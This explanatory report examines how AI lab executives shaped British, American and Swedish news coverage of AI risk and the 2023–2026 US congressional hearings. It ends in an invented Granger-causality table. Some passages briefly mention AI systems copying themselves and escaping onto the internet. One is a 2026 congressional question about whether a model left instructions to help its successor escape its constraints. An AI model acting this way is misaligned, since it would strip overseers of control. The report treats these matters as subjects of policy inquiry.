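Industry supplied more sources than any other group in British news coverage of AI well before ChatGPT. *An Industry-Led Debate*, a 2018 Oxford factsheet by Brennen and Nielsen, examined eight months of reporting in six mainstream British outlets. Nearly 60 percent of the articles centred on companies' products, announcements or initiatives. Industry accounted for 33 percent of the unique sources, almost twice as many as academia, according to the Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*.

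Most of the industry sources were chief executives or other senior executives, and industry sources outnumbered government sources six to one. These details come from the Oxford Martin School's press release *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* (2018), which also reports that 12 percent of articles referred to Musk. The release gives the 33 percent as a share of articles rather than of sources, which is a different measure because an article can have several sources or none.

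Brennen and Nielsen found that the British coverage, which was not alarmist, frequently amplified companies' self-interested claims about the value of AI. They also found that it treated AI mainly as a private commercial matter, leaving little role for public action. This treatment resembles the nondecision-making that Bachrach and Baratz described, though the companies need not have planned it. Brennen also mentioned cuts to specialist science and technology reporting, which would make journalists more dependent on what companies send them.

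Vicsek and colleagues found a similar link between speakers and tone in three American newspapers, where articles were more positive when only developers or vendors discussed their own AI tools. Overall, the newspapers were cautious and wrote more about everyday uses than about speculative futures. Industry voices were associated with positive coverage of AI in both studies, but both were done before lab executives became known for warning about AI.

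In *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, Barakat (2024) analysed a sample of *New York Times* articles from January to March 2024. Commercial technology companies employed 67 percent of the people quoted in the articles and 61 percent of those mentioned. The rest of the people quoted came from government, academia, civil society and other sectors.

Barakat also examined how the newspaper described its sources. Some articles called people from technology companies "AI experts", while another called a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, an "outside expert". One article reported that technology leaders were exploiting anti-China feeling in Washington, and that academics and civil society groups feared that talk of competition would hold back regulation. It named the industry's experts but none of these critics, so reporters can describe the competition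 frame critically and still give its critics less prominence. Barakat does not say how many articles were in the sample, and the percentages do not show what the industry's people talked about, so many of them may have been explaining a product.

No one appears to have published a count of how often the press quoted named executives on AI risk in 2025 or 2026. The closest substitute, from the media-monitoring firm Carma, covers all news about AI. *OpenAI owns the AI conversation* describes an analysis of 12,000 articles from 500 leading outlets in 37 markets in 2025. Altman received 33 percent of the coverage of AI leaders, Musk 27 percent, Huang 13 percent, Zuckerberg 9 percent, Nadella 5 percent and Amodei 4 percent.

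These shares are a poor guide to who shaped the discussion of risk. More than half of the coverage in Carma's analysis was positive, and it peaked around model launches, conferences and large investments. The power struggle between Musk and OpenAI, one of the year's main stories, put both Musk and Altman in the news for reasons unrelated to extinction. Amodei has written about catastrophe at greater length than any of the others but received about an eighth as much coverage as Altman, which suggests that warnings were not what made an executive newsworthy. The data end just before Amodei's 2026 essays, so the ranking may have changed since.

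Swedish opinion pages are a counterexample. Of the 74 articles Bruinsma and colleagues studied, academics wrote about twice as many as people from companies did. The researchers counted a risk only if it was part of an article's core argument. They found none in 32 articles and a short-term risk, meaning a concrete problem in the present or near future, in 31. Only 11 dealt with long-term risks, which covered hypothetical scenarios and threats to humanity's existence.

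This study is unusual in recording both who spoke and which risk they raised. Academics wrote eight of the 11 articles on long-term risk, including four by one mathematician. Company authors wrote one, and authors from business and academia together wrote two. No politician, non-governmental organisation or computer scientist wrote any. A few academics, rather than executives, raised the risk of extinction in these pages. Short-term risks received more attention after ChatGPT's release.

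The Swedish study's three coders divided the articles among themselves, so there is no measure of how well they agreed. One of the researchers had co-written two of the articles, one of them under a headline about AI scaremongering hiding the real problems, though colleagues coded both. The Swedish academics may also have been responding to an American debate that executives had already joined. Even so, the study shows that extinction risk can come up in a country's press without that country's own executives raising it.

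### Which dangers the news describes

Before ChatGPT, the idea of an AI race appeared in American news much more often than the idea of AI as a threat to humanity. *Contending Frames*, a Georgetown University study (Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues, 2021), searched 7.9 million articles published by 325 American news sources from 2012 to 2020 and found 125,567 that mentioned AI. The researchers then searched for phrases typical of four narratives, such as "arms race" close to a mention of AI.

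The competition narrative appeared 1,702 times, "world without work" 688 times, "economic gold rush" 670 times and "killer robots" 480 times. The killer robots narrative is the closest of the four to the catastrophe frame, because its search terms included "existential risk" and "threat to humanity". Its share of AI articles peaked in 2015, when the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots was especially active. By 2020 it appeared in 0.2 percent of AI articles, compared with 1.3 percent for competition.

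The competition narrative's lead is less impressive than it looks. Imbrie and colleagues counted rivalry between companies as well as between countries, so some of the 1,702 cases have nothing to do with China. Three press-release services (PR Newswire, PRWeb and Business Wire) also account for 509 of the cases, about 30 percent, which reflect how organisations describe themselves rather than how journalists describe AI. More than 95 percent of the articles about AI used none of the four narratives, and many were plain financial reporting.

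The Georgetown study also recorded who was mentioned alongside each narrative, most commonly political leaders and technology chief executives. Donald Trump appeared most often with the competition narrative, and Musk with the killer robots narrative. This fits the suspicion that executives are prominent in news about catastrophe, but a mention is weaker evidence than a quotation, since an article can name Musk to disagree with him.

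ChatGPT's release on November 30, 2022 led to many more news articles that mentioned danger or risk, mostly because it led to more news about AI overall. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, collected 5,846 articles from 18 popular news sites without paywalls, covering the six months before and after the release. The monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842. The share containing language of danger or risk rose from 37.7 to 44.8 percent, which took the number of such articles from about 50 a month to about 377. If the share had not changed, the number would still have reached about 317, so the growing volume of AI news explains roughly four-fifths of the increase.

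The researchers measured danger with semantic frames, which, unlike Entman's frames, are types of situation that words bring to mind. The verb "warn", for instance, implies a speaker and a message. Software labelled these situations in 49,120 sentences that mentioned AI, and the share labelled as warnings roughly tripled.

Two people then read 400 sentences containing language of danger, half from before the release and half from after. One judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35 percent of the earlier sentences and 64 percent of the later ones, and the other found a rise from 31 to 67.5 percent. Much of the increase concerned specific misuse, such as fraud. Broad or unspecified threats also roughly doubled, from 13 to 28 percent by one reader's count and from 16 to 30.5 percent by the other's. Some of these vague threats may have been about extinction, but the study did not categorize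 extinction separately.

Ryazanov and colleagues also found more reported statements and more references to people in leading positions. They concluded that experts and leaders had become more central to the discussion. Their leadership category combines executives with heads of government and lawmakers, so these results cannot show that executives in particular became more central.

Talk of danger may also reflect the habits of the press. *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) compared 8,924 articles about AI published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. Two language models identified the moral of each story, such as a lesson about greed or progress, and rated the article as negative, neutral or positive. North American articles were 15.1 percentage points more likely than the others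 to carry a cautionary moral. The gap shrank to 5.0 points after the researchers allowed for how negative each article was.

Piper and Pearman added 4,000 articles on other subjects to find out whether AI was a special case. They estimated that 33.1 percent of North American articles about AI were negative, compared with 40.8 percent of those about other subjects. In the other three regions, at most 14.7 percent of AI articles and 24.5 percent of other articles were negative. If executives' warnings had made North American coverage of AI exceptionally gloomy, it should have been more negative than coverage of other subjects, but it was somewhat less negative.

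The drop from 15.1 to 5.0 points deserves less weight than this comparison. An article about a dangerous chatbot is negative partly because it is a warning, so adjusting for negativity removes some of the caution the researchers wanted to measure. The two models' keyword rankings also showed only low to moderate agreement, although human readers judged most of the keywords relevant. Because the study did not record who spoke, it cannot distinguish an executive's warning from a critic's.

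### How much of the coverage concerns extinction

Two related studies sort news about AI by the type of harm it describes. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used 12,385 articles from 105 outlets in six countries, published from January 2022 to October 2024, that reported harms or other negative effects of AI. A language model, GPT-4o, summarised each harm and assigned it to one of seven categories. Its categories had an F1 score of 0.90 when compared with the researchers' hand coding of 300 summaries.

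The table gives the percentage of each country's articles that mentioned four of the categories. An article can appear in more than one column.

| Country | Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Malicious use | Discrimination and toxic content | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 37.3 | 31.1 | 20.2 | 19.5 |
| United Kingdom | 36.8 | 38.0 | 21.2 | 18.4 |
| India | 28.9 | 34.5 | 15.5 | 16.4 |
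| Australia | 34.5 | 38.6 | 20.5 | 21.9 |
| Israel | 25.1 | 34.9 | 25.9 | 15.4 |
| South Africa | 44.6 | 32.5 | 24.2 | 18.9 |

Extinction falls under another category, the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems, which appeared in 20.0 percent of American articles. That figure overstates the attention to extinction, because the category also includes systems that work badly. Within it, left-leaning American outlets tended to cover unreliable products, such as a chatbot whose safeguards are easy to break, while right-leaning outlets focused more on mass harm, extinction and loss of control over civilisation.

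Malicious use appeared in 43.1 percent of articles from right-leaning outlets, a higher share than in any other group of American outlets, but some of those articles were about the government using AI to promote left-wing ideas. Two outlets can therefore give the same risk category similar coverage while warning readers about different threats.

An earlier study by the same researchers, *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), counted existential risks as a separate category. It examined 16,312 articles from 27 countries that reported harms from AI. Existential risks, which included human extinction, loss of control and AI whose goals conflict with human interests, appeared in 7.24 percent of them. Societal risks, such as job losses and political deception, appeared in 50.6 percent, and risks to legal and other rights in 32.9 percent. The researchers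 had started with 42,853 articles about AI, so fewer than 3 percent of those mentioned existential risk as one of AI's harms.

The machine coding was weaker in this study. Two human coders agreed almost perfectly on 1,060 summaries (alpha 0.97), but GPT-4o's overall F1 score was only 0.60. The researchers therefore reported results only for categories in which the model found at least 70 percent of the cases the human coders identified. If it missed 30 percent of existential cases and flagged none wrongly, the true share would be about 10 percent. The catastrophe frame is also wider than the existential category, because the researchers put advice on building biological weapons under content safety, along with child abuse material and other harmful output. But content safety appeared in only 8.29 percent of articles, so adding all of it would not change the overall finding.

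Contrary to a common impression, extinction did not dominate news coverage of AI's harms between 2022 and late 2024. Bruinsma and colleagues wrote that much media attention since March 2023 had focused on long-term risks and fears of extinction, although their own Swedish sample contained few articles on the subject. A front-page story about extinction is easier to remember than ten short reports on fraud, but a content analysis that counts articles gives each one the same weight.

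Privacy and discrimination each appeared in about 13 percent of the articles in the 27-country study, nearly twice as many as existential risk. Warnings of extinction evidently did not crowd these issues out of the news, though both might have received more coverage if executives had talked about something else.

The pattern of extinction coverage is not clear evidence of American executives' influence. Allaham and colleagues found the highest shares in Europe and the Middle East, at 9.0 percent, although most of the leading labs are in the United States. Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk more often than left-leaning ones (9.1 percent versus 6.8 percent). All of these outlets had access to executives' statements, so editors' choices must account for some of the difference.

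This finding may not hold for every outlet or period. The researchers could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they had identified, mainly because of paywalls and missing pages, and newspapers that legislators read closely may differ from free websites. An average over almost three years can also hide a short period of heavy coverage of extinction, such as the weeks around the extinction statement of May 2023. The data stop in October 2024, and none of these studies measures how often extinction appears in the news of 2026.

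### When coverage follows an executive's statement

Journalists report a warning from the head of a large company because of who gives it, so articles about the warning show that the executive has access to the press. The executive has set the agenda only if other coverage also gives the risk more prominence than it would have without the warning. Experiments are better than article counts for testing whether the coverage makes readers worry more.

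The extinction statement can explain almost none of the rise in danger language after ChatGPT's release, because the articles that Ryazanov and colleagues collected end on May 31, 2023, one day after the statement appeared. Altman's Senate testimony came only in that last month. The Future of Life Institute's call for a pause came earlier, in March, but newspapers could have been responding to the researchers who signed it as easily as to the executives. Ryazanov and colleagues do not claim that even ChatGPT caused the change.

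Journalists also prompt some of the statements they report. Altman said "lights out for all of us" when asked about the worst case. An article quoting him would count as coverage of an executive's warning, even though the questioner chose the subject. Vicsek and colleagues describe a similar two-way relationship between elite newspapers and policymakers. Policymakers take ideas from these newspapers, while public and private organisations give the newspapers information.

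A better test would exclude articles that merely report an executive's words and examine the rest. Suppose a newspaper normally publishes five articles a week that mention extinction from AI. In the week after a chief executive's warning, it publishes 20, of which 15 are about the warning itself. The executive has gained publicity, but the newspaper's other reporting has not changed. If the newspaper were still publishing ten such articles a week a month later, and most of them did not mention the executive, it would be more plausible that the warning had influenced its coverage. It would be even more plausible if no similar increase had followed a comparable warning from an academic in a month with no major AI release.

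## Congressional hearings: who testified and what legislators repeated

Official transcripts of congressional hearings preserve what executives and legislators said and in what order, which makes them the best public record for tracing how legislators adopt executives' ideas. The 2023 hearings contain clear cases of such adoption, but in several of the most quoted examples the senator raised the idea before the executive did.

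### How committees choose witnesses

The majority party in the House or Senate chairs that chamber's committees. The chair schedules hearings, sets their subjects and picks most of the witnesses, usually after consulting the ranking member, the other party's senior member on the committee.

On May 16, 2023, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee opened a series of hearings called "Oversight of AI" with testimony from Altman. The subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, told Altman that the senators wanted him there because he had been constructive in drawing attention to AI's pitfalls as well as its promise (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I*, 2024, official transcript). Altman's earlier warnings had helped win him the invitation, which is a kind of influence. But Blumenthal evidently took the dangers seriously before Altman testified, so their agreement at the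 hearing is weak evidence of who persuaded whom.

The order in which people speak at a hearing also doesn't reliably show who influenced whom. Blumenthal thanked Altman and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, for meeting privately with senators, and Senator Cory Booker of New Jersey mentioned earlier conversations with Altman. Senators also read written testimony before a hearing starts. A senator who raises a subject before the witness does may therefore have already learned of it from that witness.

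### Six hearings and 21 witnesses

In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied all six "Oversight of AI" hearings that Blumenthal's subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, about 15 hours of testimony. Three dealt with rules and legislation, and the others with journalism, election deepfakes and the views of industry insiders. Leach sorted the witnesses by affiliation, then labelled passages of one to six lines by theme and looked for ideas that industry witnesses and senators shared. The analysis drew on Steven Lukes's older argument that power can work by shaping what people believe their interests to be, and on Langdon Winner's that broad beliefs about technology affect how societies govern new inventions.

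Leach writes that participants "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry". Leach counts 21 witnesses in one place but writes elsewhere that industry supplied ten of sixteen. The paper's appendix lists 21 people, whose totals by category are as follows.

| Category in Leach's appendix | Witnesses |
|---|---|
| Technology industry only | 8 |
| Technology industry combined with academia or AI ethics research | 3 |
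| Formerly in the technology industry | 2 |
| Academia only | 3 |
| Academia, formerly civil society | 1 |
| Media companies and trade associations | 3 |
| Government | 1 |

Eight of the 21 witnesses came from industry on a strict count, 11 if people with mixed affiliations are included, and 13 if former employees are too. Industry was the largest group on every count, but "overwhelmingly" is too strong a word for its share. The wider counts also include some of the industry's critics, such as Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist who had signed the call for a six-month pause. Only two witnesses, Altman and Amodei, ran frontier labs. Three of the eight from industry ran much smaller companies and testified at the hearing on election deepfakes.

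The witness list includes no trade union or civil rights organisation. The subcommittee's leaders chose the witnesses, and nothing in the record suggests that companies asked the leaders to leave anyone out.

Leach identifies three understandings of AI that industry witnesses often invoked and senators took up. The first is that AI will bring tremendous benefits, which in Leach's view makes its present harms seem worth accepting. The second is that AI is inevitable, so laws to limit its spread are neither possible nor desirable. Leach calls the third "AI nationalism", the belief that American companies are building technology that carries American values and that heavy regulation would be foreign to those values. It overlaps with the competition frame but also includes appeals to small business, free markets and free expression.

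These ideas recur in the hearings, but it is harder to say how common they were, because Leach chose and labelled the passages without a second coder and presents representative examples rather than counts. Witnesses from outside industry also promoted the ideas. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made one of the most extravagant claims about benefits, that human-level AI would be worth at least $14 quadrillion. In the same statement, he asked how people could keep power over machines more powerful than themselves.

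### Who spoke first

Leach's main evidence that senators took up the industry's message is that they repeated its claims about benefits but dropped the qualifications. Altman told the May 2023 hearing that OpenAI hoped to build tools that could one day help address climate change and cure cancer, but added that its systems could not yet do so. Leach compares this testimony with statements by two senators. Dick Durbin of Illinois, who chaired the full Judiciary Committee, called AI's potential enormous and said that drug companies could use it to find new treatments. At the second hearing, Blumenthal included curing cancer in a list of "enormously productive uses".

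The difference in caution is real, but the senators did not get these claims from Altman's testimony. Durbin made his remark in an opening statement, before Altman had spoken. Blumenthal made his two months after Altman testified, but he had already mentioned "the promises of curing cancer" when he opened the first hearing, also before Altman spoke. The senators may have picked up such claims from companies' publicity or in private meetings.

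The examples of inevitability have the same problem. Leach quotes William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, as saying that the AI genie was already out of the bottle, and then quotes Booker using the same metaphor, but Booker spoke at the first hearing and Dally at the third. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and AI entrepreneur who sat beside Altman at the first hearing, replied to Booker that there were more genies to come from more bottles, and that people might not want to release all of them.

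On AI nationalism, Leach writes that senators took up the link between American values and unfettered development after industry representatives had laid it out. The main example is Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, who worried at the first hearing that China was building AI to reinforce the values of its Communist Party. Altman had already called American leadership critical, but before that, Josh Hawley of Missouri, the subcommittee's ranking member, had mentioned AI development in China, and Blumenthal had talked of leading the world in technology while promoting democratic values. Leach also places one of Dally's remarks about preserving the American lead in the first hearing, where Dally was not a witness. He actually made it after Coons spoke.

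The discussion of a pause fits Leach's account better. Near the end of the May hearing, Hawley asked whether the witnesses supported the six-month moratorium that the Future of Life Institute had proposed. Altman replied that audits and safety standards mattered more than a pause of fixed length, though he expected that developers would sometimes need to stop. Blumenthal then warned that the rest of the world would not wait, and Booker said that nobody was going to pause. Both senators rejected the pause after Altman did, but Blumenthal gave a reason that Altman had not, which was that America's adversaries were moving ahead.

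Leach's study covers only one series of hearings. Comparing it with others would help separate the witnesses' effect from the senators' existing habits of speech. If senators talked about genies and cures for cancer just as often when no executive was present, the testimony could not explain it. There were other hearings to compare. According to *The Future is Here* (2023), a client note from the law firm Crowell & Moring, the subcommittee's second hearing was already the Judiciary Committee's fifth on AI that year. On the morning of Altman's testimony, the Senate's Homeland Security Committee held its own hearing on the government's use of AI.

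### Licences and liability

Altman suggested that the government might combine licensing and testing requirements for developing and releasing models above a certain level of capability. Licensing is a stronger example of legislators taking up a witness's idea, because no senator had mentioned licences in the opening statements.

Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, developed the idea furthest. He noted that a nuclear power plant needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and asked whether AI tools should need one too. Altman said OpenAI had been calling for this. Graham concluded that Congress should empower an agency to issue and revoke licences. When Montgomery said IBM saw no need for a new agency, he told her he couldn't understand her position.

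Other senators asked Altman for details. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked each witness for two or three rules they would impose if they were king or queen for a day. Altman proposed a licensing agency, required safety tests before a model's release (for instance, on whether it can copy itself and escape onto the internet) and independent audits. Kennedy asked if Altman would be qualified to administer such rules. Altman said he loved his current job and offered to recommend qualified people, so Kennedy had in effect asked the head of a company to suggest who might regulate it.

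Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, asked which models a law should cover. Altman said a threshold of computing power would be the easiest to write, but he would prefer one based on capabilities, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping to create new biological agents. Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, could not imagine a licensing scheme large enough for such a varied technology. Altman explained that he wanted it for future systems approaching artificial general intelligence rather than current ones, and she agreed that those future systems would need serious treatment. By the end of the hearing, Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, was saying that nobody should build an AI system without a licence and independent testing.

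Some of this enthusiasm predated Altman's testimony. Welch told the hearing that he had sponsored a bill for a digital regulator the year before, while he was in the House. Axios' *Bennet updates digital agency bill* (2023) reports that Senator Michael Bennet of Colorado reintroduced his own 2022 bill with Welch two days after the hearing. The new text dealt more explicitly with AI, and the idea of an agency had "gained steam" since Altman endorsed one. The revision was probably under way before the hearing, since two days is very little time to write a bill. Altman's support seems to have given the sponsors of an existing proposal an opportunity to advance it, much as Kingdon's account of policy windows would predict.

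Graham next joined Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, in proposing a Digital Consumer Protection Commission in July 2023. The proposal also served an older aim. In SiliconANGLE's *Senators propose creating new agency for regulating big tech* (2023), Graham says he has been looking for ways to empower consumers against Big Tech "for years". The bill included an office to license dominant platforms, so a company would need a licence because of its size rather than what its models could do. Tech Policy Press' *Senators propose a licensing agency for AI and other digital things* says that specialists in AI ethics had long discussed an "FDA for AI", modelled on the agency that approves new medicines in the United States. Altman and Marcus had brought the idea renewed attention.

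In May, the subcommittee's leaders had doubts about creating a new agency. Hawley said that agencies usually end up under the control of the interests they regulate, and preferred to let people harmed by AI sue the companies. Blumenthal warned that companies would "run circles around" a new agency that lacked money and scientific expertise. By the second hearing, on July 25, Blumenthal had changed his emphasis and concluded that some kind of regulatory agency was necessary, along with licences for companies engaged in high-risk AI development (hearing transcript, also published as Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I*, 2024).

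Blumenthal's shift is better evidence of influence than simple agreement would be, because he had first voiced reservations on the record. The shift was modest, since in May he had objected to a weak agency rather than to any agency. Altman also cannot take sole credit for it. Marcus had asked for a cabinet-level organisation and a safety review like the FDA's, and Bengio and Russell supported licensing at the July hearing. Without Altman's testimony, Blumenthal would still have heard the case for a regulator, though from people less able to attract press coverage.

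Leach writes that neither Altman nor Blumenthal was willing to consider regulation that would slow AI or limit the power of the companies developing it. That claim is hard to reconcile with their support for licences, which a regulator could refuse or withdraw. Although the licensing proposal was well received at the hearing, Congress has not enacted it.

Hearings can make legislators' ideas look as if they came from the witnesses. In May, Blumenthal, Durbin and Graham all raised Section 230, the law that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post. Blumenthal mentioned that he had advocated abolishing it some 15 years earlier. Graham asked Altman whether OpenAI was claiming its protection, and Altman said that it was not. The witnesses accepted the senators' position that Section 230 should not protect AI companies. In July, Blumenthal said that panellists had told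 the subcommittee this, and that he and Hawley had therefore introduced a bill to say so.

### Which dangers the senators discussed

Blumenthal brought up extinction in the May hearing by quoting Altman's 2015 warning about superhuman machine intelligence. He then suggested that Altman might have had in mind the effect on jobs, which Blumenthal called his own "biggest nightmare". Altman's reply was about jobs. Marcus objected that unemployment was not Altman's worst fear, and that Altman had never said what was. Altman then said he feared the industry might cause significant harm to the world, and that this could happen in many ways.

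The committee had heard an executive's words about extinction, but the senator turned them into a question about employment, and the executive accepted the change until an academic pressed him. Kennedy described catastrophe most bluntly that day, asking the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might use the technology to kill everyone.

Most of the senators' questions were about nearer problems than extinction, especially election misinformation and musicians' copyright. They also asked about local newspapers, privacy, children, and how well the models worked in languages other than English. Discrimination in housing, credit and hiring came up only briefly. Towards the end Hawley read out a list of the risks he had noted: lost jobs, invasion of privacy, manipulation of behaviour and opinion, and damage to elections. Altman said the hearing had spent most of its time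 on current risks, which he thought appropriate, and asked the senators to make time for the risks of more capable systems too.

Altman gained a good deal of trust. Durbin said he could not recall large companies ever pleading with Congress to regulate them. Blumenthal called the witnesses' willingness to help write rules genuine. Marcus, who had told the senators not to rely on companies' promises, said Altman's fears were sincere. A reputation for candour may help an executive more than having legislators adopt any single phrase, but a transcript cannot show how much access it later brought.

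### Amodei's warning about biological weapons

The second hearing came closer to framing AI as a catastrophic risk. Amodei divided AI's dangers into short-term ones such as bias and misinformation, medium-term ones from misuse, and the long-term possibility that autonomous systems might threaten humanity. He concentrated on one medium-term danger, the misuse of biology. Some steps in making a biological weapon, he said, require specialised knowledge that can't be found through Google or in a textbook. In a six-month study with biosecurity experts, Anthropic had found that existing AI tools could fill in some of those steps, though incompletely and unreliably. Amodei extrapolated that there was a substantial risk that AI systems would be able to fill in all of them within two to three years.

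He asked for control over the supply chain of chips and models, compulsory safety tests before release, and funding for research on how to test. Unlike Altman, he did not mind whether a new or existing agency did the work, as long as it started soon.

Blumenthal had read the witnesses' written statements and cited them in his opening remarks, saying that several witnesses expected the most severe biological dangers within two years. Later he said that all three agreed that "superhuman AI" was perhaps only a couple of years away, which none of them had quite said. Amodei's estimate of two to three years was for help with biological weapons, and he expected truly autonomous systems to take longer, though perhaps not much longer. Bengio reminded Blumenthal that superhuman AI might be a few years away or a couple of decades. This is a clearer example than the cancer case of the loss of qualification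 that Leach describes, and here it made a danger rather than a benefit look more certain.

Besides Amodei, Bengio and Russell were also possible sources of what legislators repeated. Bengio warned of losing control of superhuman AI and asked for research on defences against "rogue" systems. Russell wanted a compulsory off switch for systems that break into other computers or copy themselves. Both academics proposed more drastic measures than Amodei did. Executives also influenced academics, since Bengio cited Altman's May testimony to support his own. Altman had said that the technology could go "quite wrong", which Bengio recalled more strongly as "terribly wrong".

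Blumenthal said that concern also came from the public. People in Connecticut kept calling AI "scary", he said, and the image of a machine out of control held their attention. He had contributed to some of that fear himself. He had opened the first hearing with an AI-generated imitation of his voice reading a speech written by ChatGPT, and he reported that it had frightened many who heard it. Concern was passing back and forth between a politician and the public, which doesn't fit a simple account in which it starts with executives.

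After three opening statements about biological weapons and loss of control, Blumenthal first asked about threats to the 2024 election. Hawley asked about Google's investment in Anthropic, reportedly $300 million for at least a tenth of the company, and about workers in Kenya who had earned as little as $1.46 an hour screening violent and sexual material for ChatGPT. Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, asked about fake political videos and telephone scams, and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, asked about country musicians.

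Senator Josh Hawley took up Amodei's recommendation to secure the supply chain, but moved it from the catastrophe frame to the competition frame. Amodei had mainly meant keeping advanced chips and models out of the wrong hands. Hawley asked whether the United States should restrict components made in China, and what a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would do to AI production. He ended by calling for rapid economic decoupling from China. Amodei played some part in this shift, since he had spoken of preserving America's lead and agreed that moving chip production to the United States was essential. The summary of Hawley's questions in his office's *Hawley, Blumenthal Hold Hearing On Principles For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023) lists Big Tech's role in smaller AI firms, supply chains and the offshoring of jobs.

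### The closed forums of 2023

That autumn much of the Senate's discussion of AI moved into closed meetings. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic majority leader, held nine "AI Insight Forums" between September and December. The first brought Altman, Musk, Zuckerberg, Nadella and Huang together with union leaders, civil rights advocates and researchers, a group in some ways broader than the witnesses at Blumenthal's hearings. Schumer told reporters afterwards that everyone had raised a hand when he asked whether government should have a role in regulating AI.

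Reporters and the public could not attend the forums, and there is no public transcript to compare with the hearing transcripts. The show of hands is not very informative, because people who want licences and people who want subsidies could give the same answer to so general a question. The forums gave executives access to dozens of senators at once and may have mattered more than any hearing, but outsiders cannot check who introduced an idea, who repeated it or who objected.

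### From "oversight" to "winning the AI race"

Altman testified in the Senate again on May 8, 2025, this time before the Commerce Committee. Republicans had since won control of the chamber and the White House. He appeared at the hearing, titled "Winning the AI Race: Strengthening US Capabilities in Computing and Innovation", with Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, Michael Intrator of the data-centre company CoreWeave and Brad Smith of Microsoft. All four witnesses were executives, with no counterpart to Marcus, Bengio or Russell.

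Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, describes a shift in some of the executives' positions. Altman said it would be "disastrous" to require developers to vet their systems before release. Two years earlier, he had told Kennedy that models should have to pass specific tests before deployment. When asked whether the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, should set standards for AI, he said it could be helpful but he did not think it was necessary. He later said he favoured sensible regulation that "does not slow us down".

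The committee's chair, Ted Cruz of Texas, set the subject before any executive spoke. He said that America had to beat China, and blamed European-style rules for Europe's slower growth. He announced a bill to remove barriers to AI and prevent what he saw as needless regulation by the states. He also complained that many in the industry had "foolishly" supported a gentler version of the Biden administration's approach. Cruz was criticising companies for having taken the sort of position Altman presented to the Senate in 2023, and was clearly not repeating it himself.

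Altman then adapted his testimony to Cruz, the chair. He said Cruz's remarks had inspired him to depart from his script, told a story about growing up during the internet boom, and added that he did not want to live in Europe either. Critics would call it uptake if a senator responded to an executive this way.

The change of majority doesn't explain everything. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, also opened with the need to beat China, though she wanted Congress to revive bills on AI standards. The Commerce Committee deals with industry and trade, so its members might have asked about data centres and exports under either party. Altman had also changed his emphasis before he testified. His *Washington Post* essay predated the election, and OpenAI requested relief from state laws two months before the hearing.

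Both frames were already available to Altman in 2023. When Welch asked that May what could go wrong with an AI agency, Altman first answered that it might slow American industry so much that China or another country moved ahead. The senators mostly asked him what rules to write that year, whereas in 2025 the chair asked how to win. Most plausibly, the committee changed the subject, while Altman had already changed the remedy he wanted. The transcript cannot show whether he did so out of conviction or because he anticipated what the new majority would accept.

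### The demand for testimony under oath

In August 2026 some legislators wanted to question the executives about the previous month's AI security incidents, not only ask for their policy advice. *House Democrats want AI CEOs under oath* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a letter to House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, from Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. The signatories asked for public hearings on what had caused the incidents, whether the companies had been negligent, and what regulation would prevent a repeat. They wanted both the chief executives and independent experts to testify.

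Altman and Amodei had already testified under oath before the Judiciary subcommittee in 2023, when senators treated them mainly as guides to a technology that few people understood. The House Democrats wanted them to account for what their companies' systems had done. Casar's office also sent the companies letters with numbered questions to answer by August 24. One question to OpenAI was whether a model had left instructions to help its successor escape its constraints.

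Loss of control, which had taken up little of the May 2023 hearing, was now the main subject of a demand from members of Congress. The immediate cause was a set of incidents rather than an executive's speech. Their letter called the incidents a possible canary in the coal mine, and three years of warnings may have prepared legislators to read them that way. Determining how much the warnings contributed would require evidence from before and after the incidents.

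The demand was also not binding because, as Stanciuc explains, members of the minority party could not convene a hearing, compel a witness or issue a subpoena. The decision lay with Johnson and the Republican committee chairs. Altman had met Johnson that June during a visit to Washington, where he urged Congress to fund AI testing rather than require government approval of models. Johnson called the meeting very good and productive, and described a "light touch" framework for preventing some of the technology's harms.

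## Statistical and field studies of what moves legislators' attention

Hearing transcripts show what individual senators repeated on a particular day. To learn what moves legislators' attention more generally, researchers count messages over many weeks or randomly vary the messages they send to legislators. Such studies of AI mostly use data from before ChatGPT, and none isolates the influence of lab executives.

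### How a time-series study works

In a time-series study of influence, a researcher counts how often each of two groups mentions a subject each week. The researcher forecasts one group's count from its own earlier counts, then adds the other group's earlier counts and checks whether the forecast improves by more than chance would explain. If it does, statisticians say that the other group "Granger-causes" the first, although the test doesn't establish causation.

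In the invented example below, executives and legislators post messages about extinction for seven weeks. One forecast of the legislators' weekly count is their own count from the week before. The other is the executives' count from the week before plus three.

| Week | Executives' messages | Legislators' messages | Forecast from legislators' previous week | Forecast from executives' previous week |
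|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 | | |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 2 | 13 | 5 | 13 |
| 5 | 2 | 5 | 13 | 5 |
| 6 | 8 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
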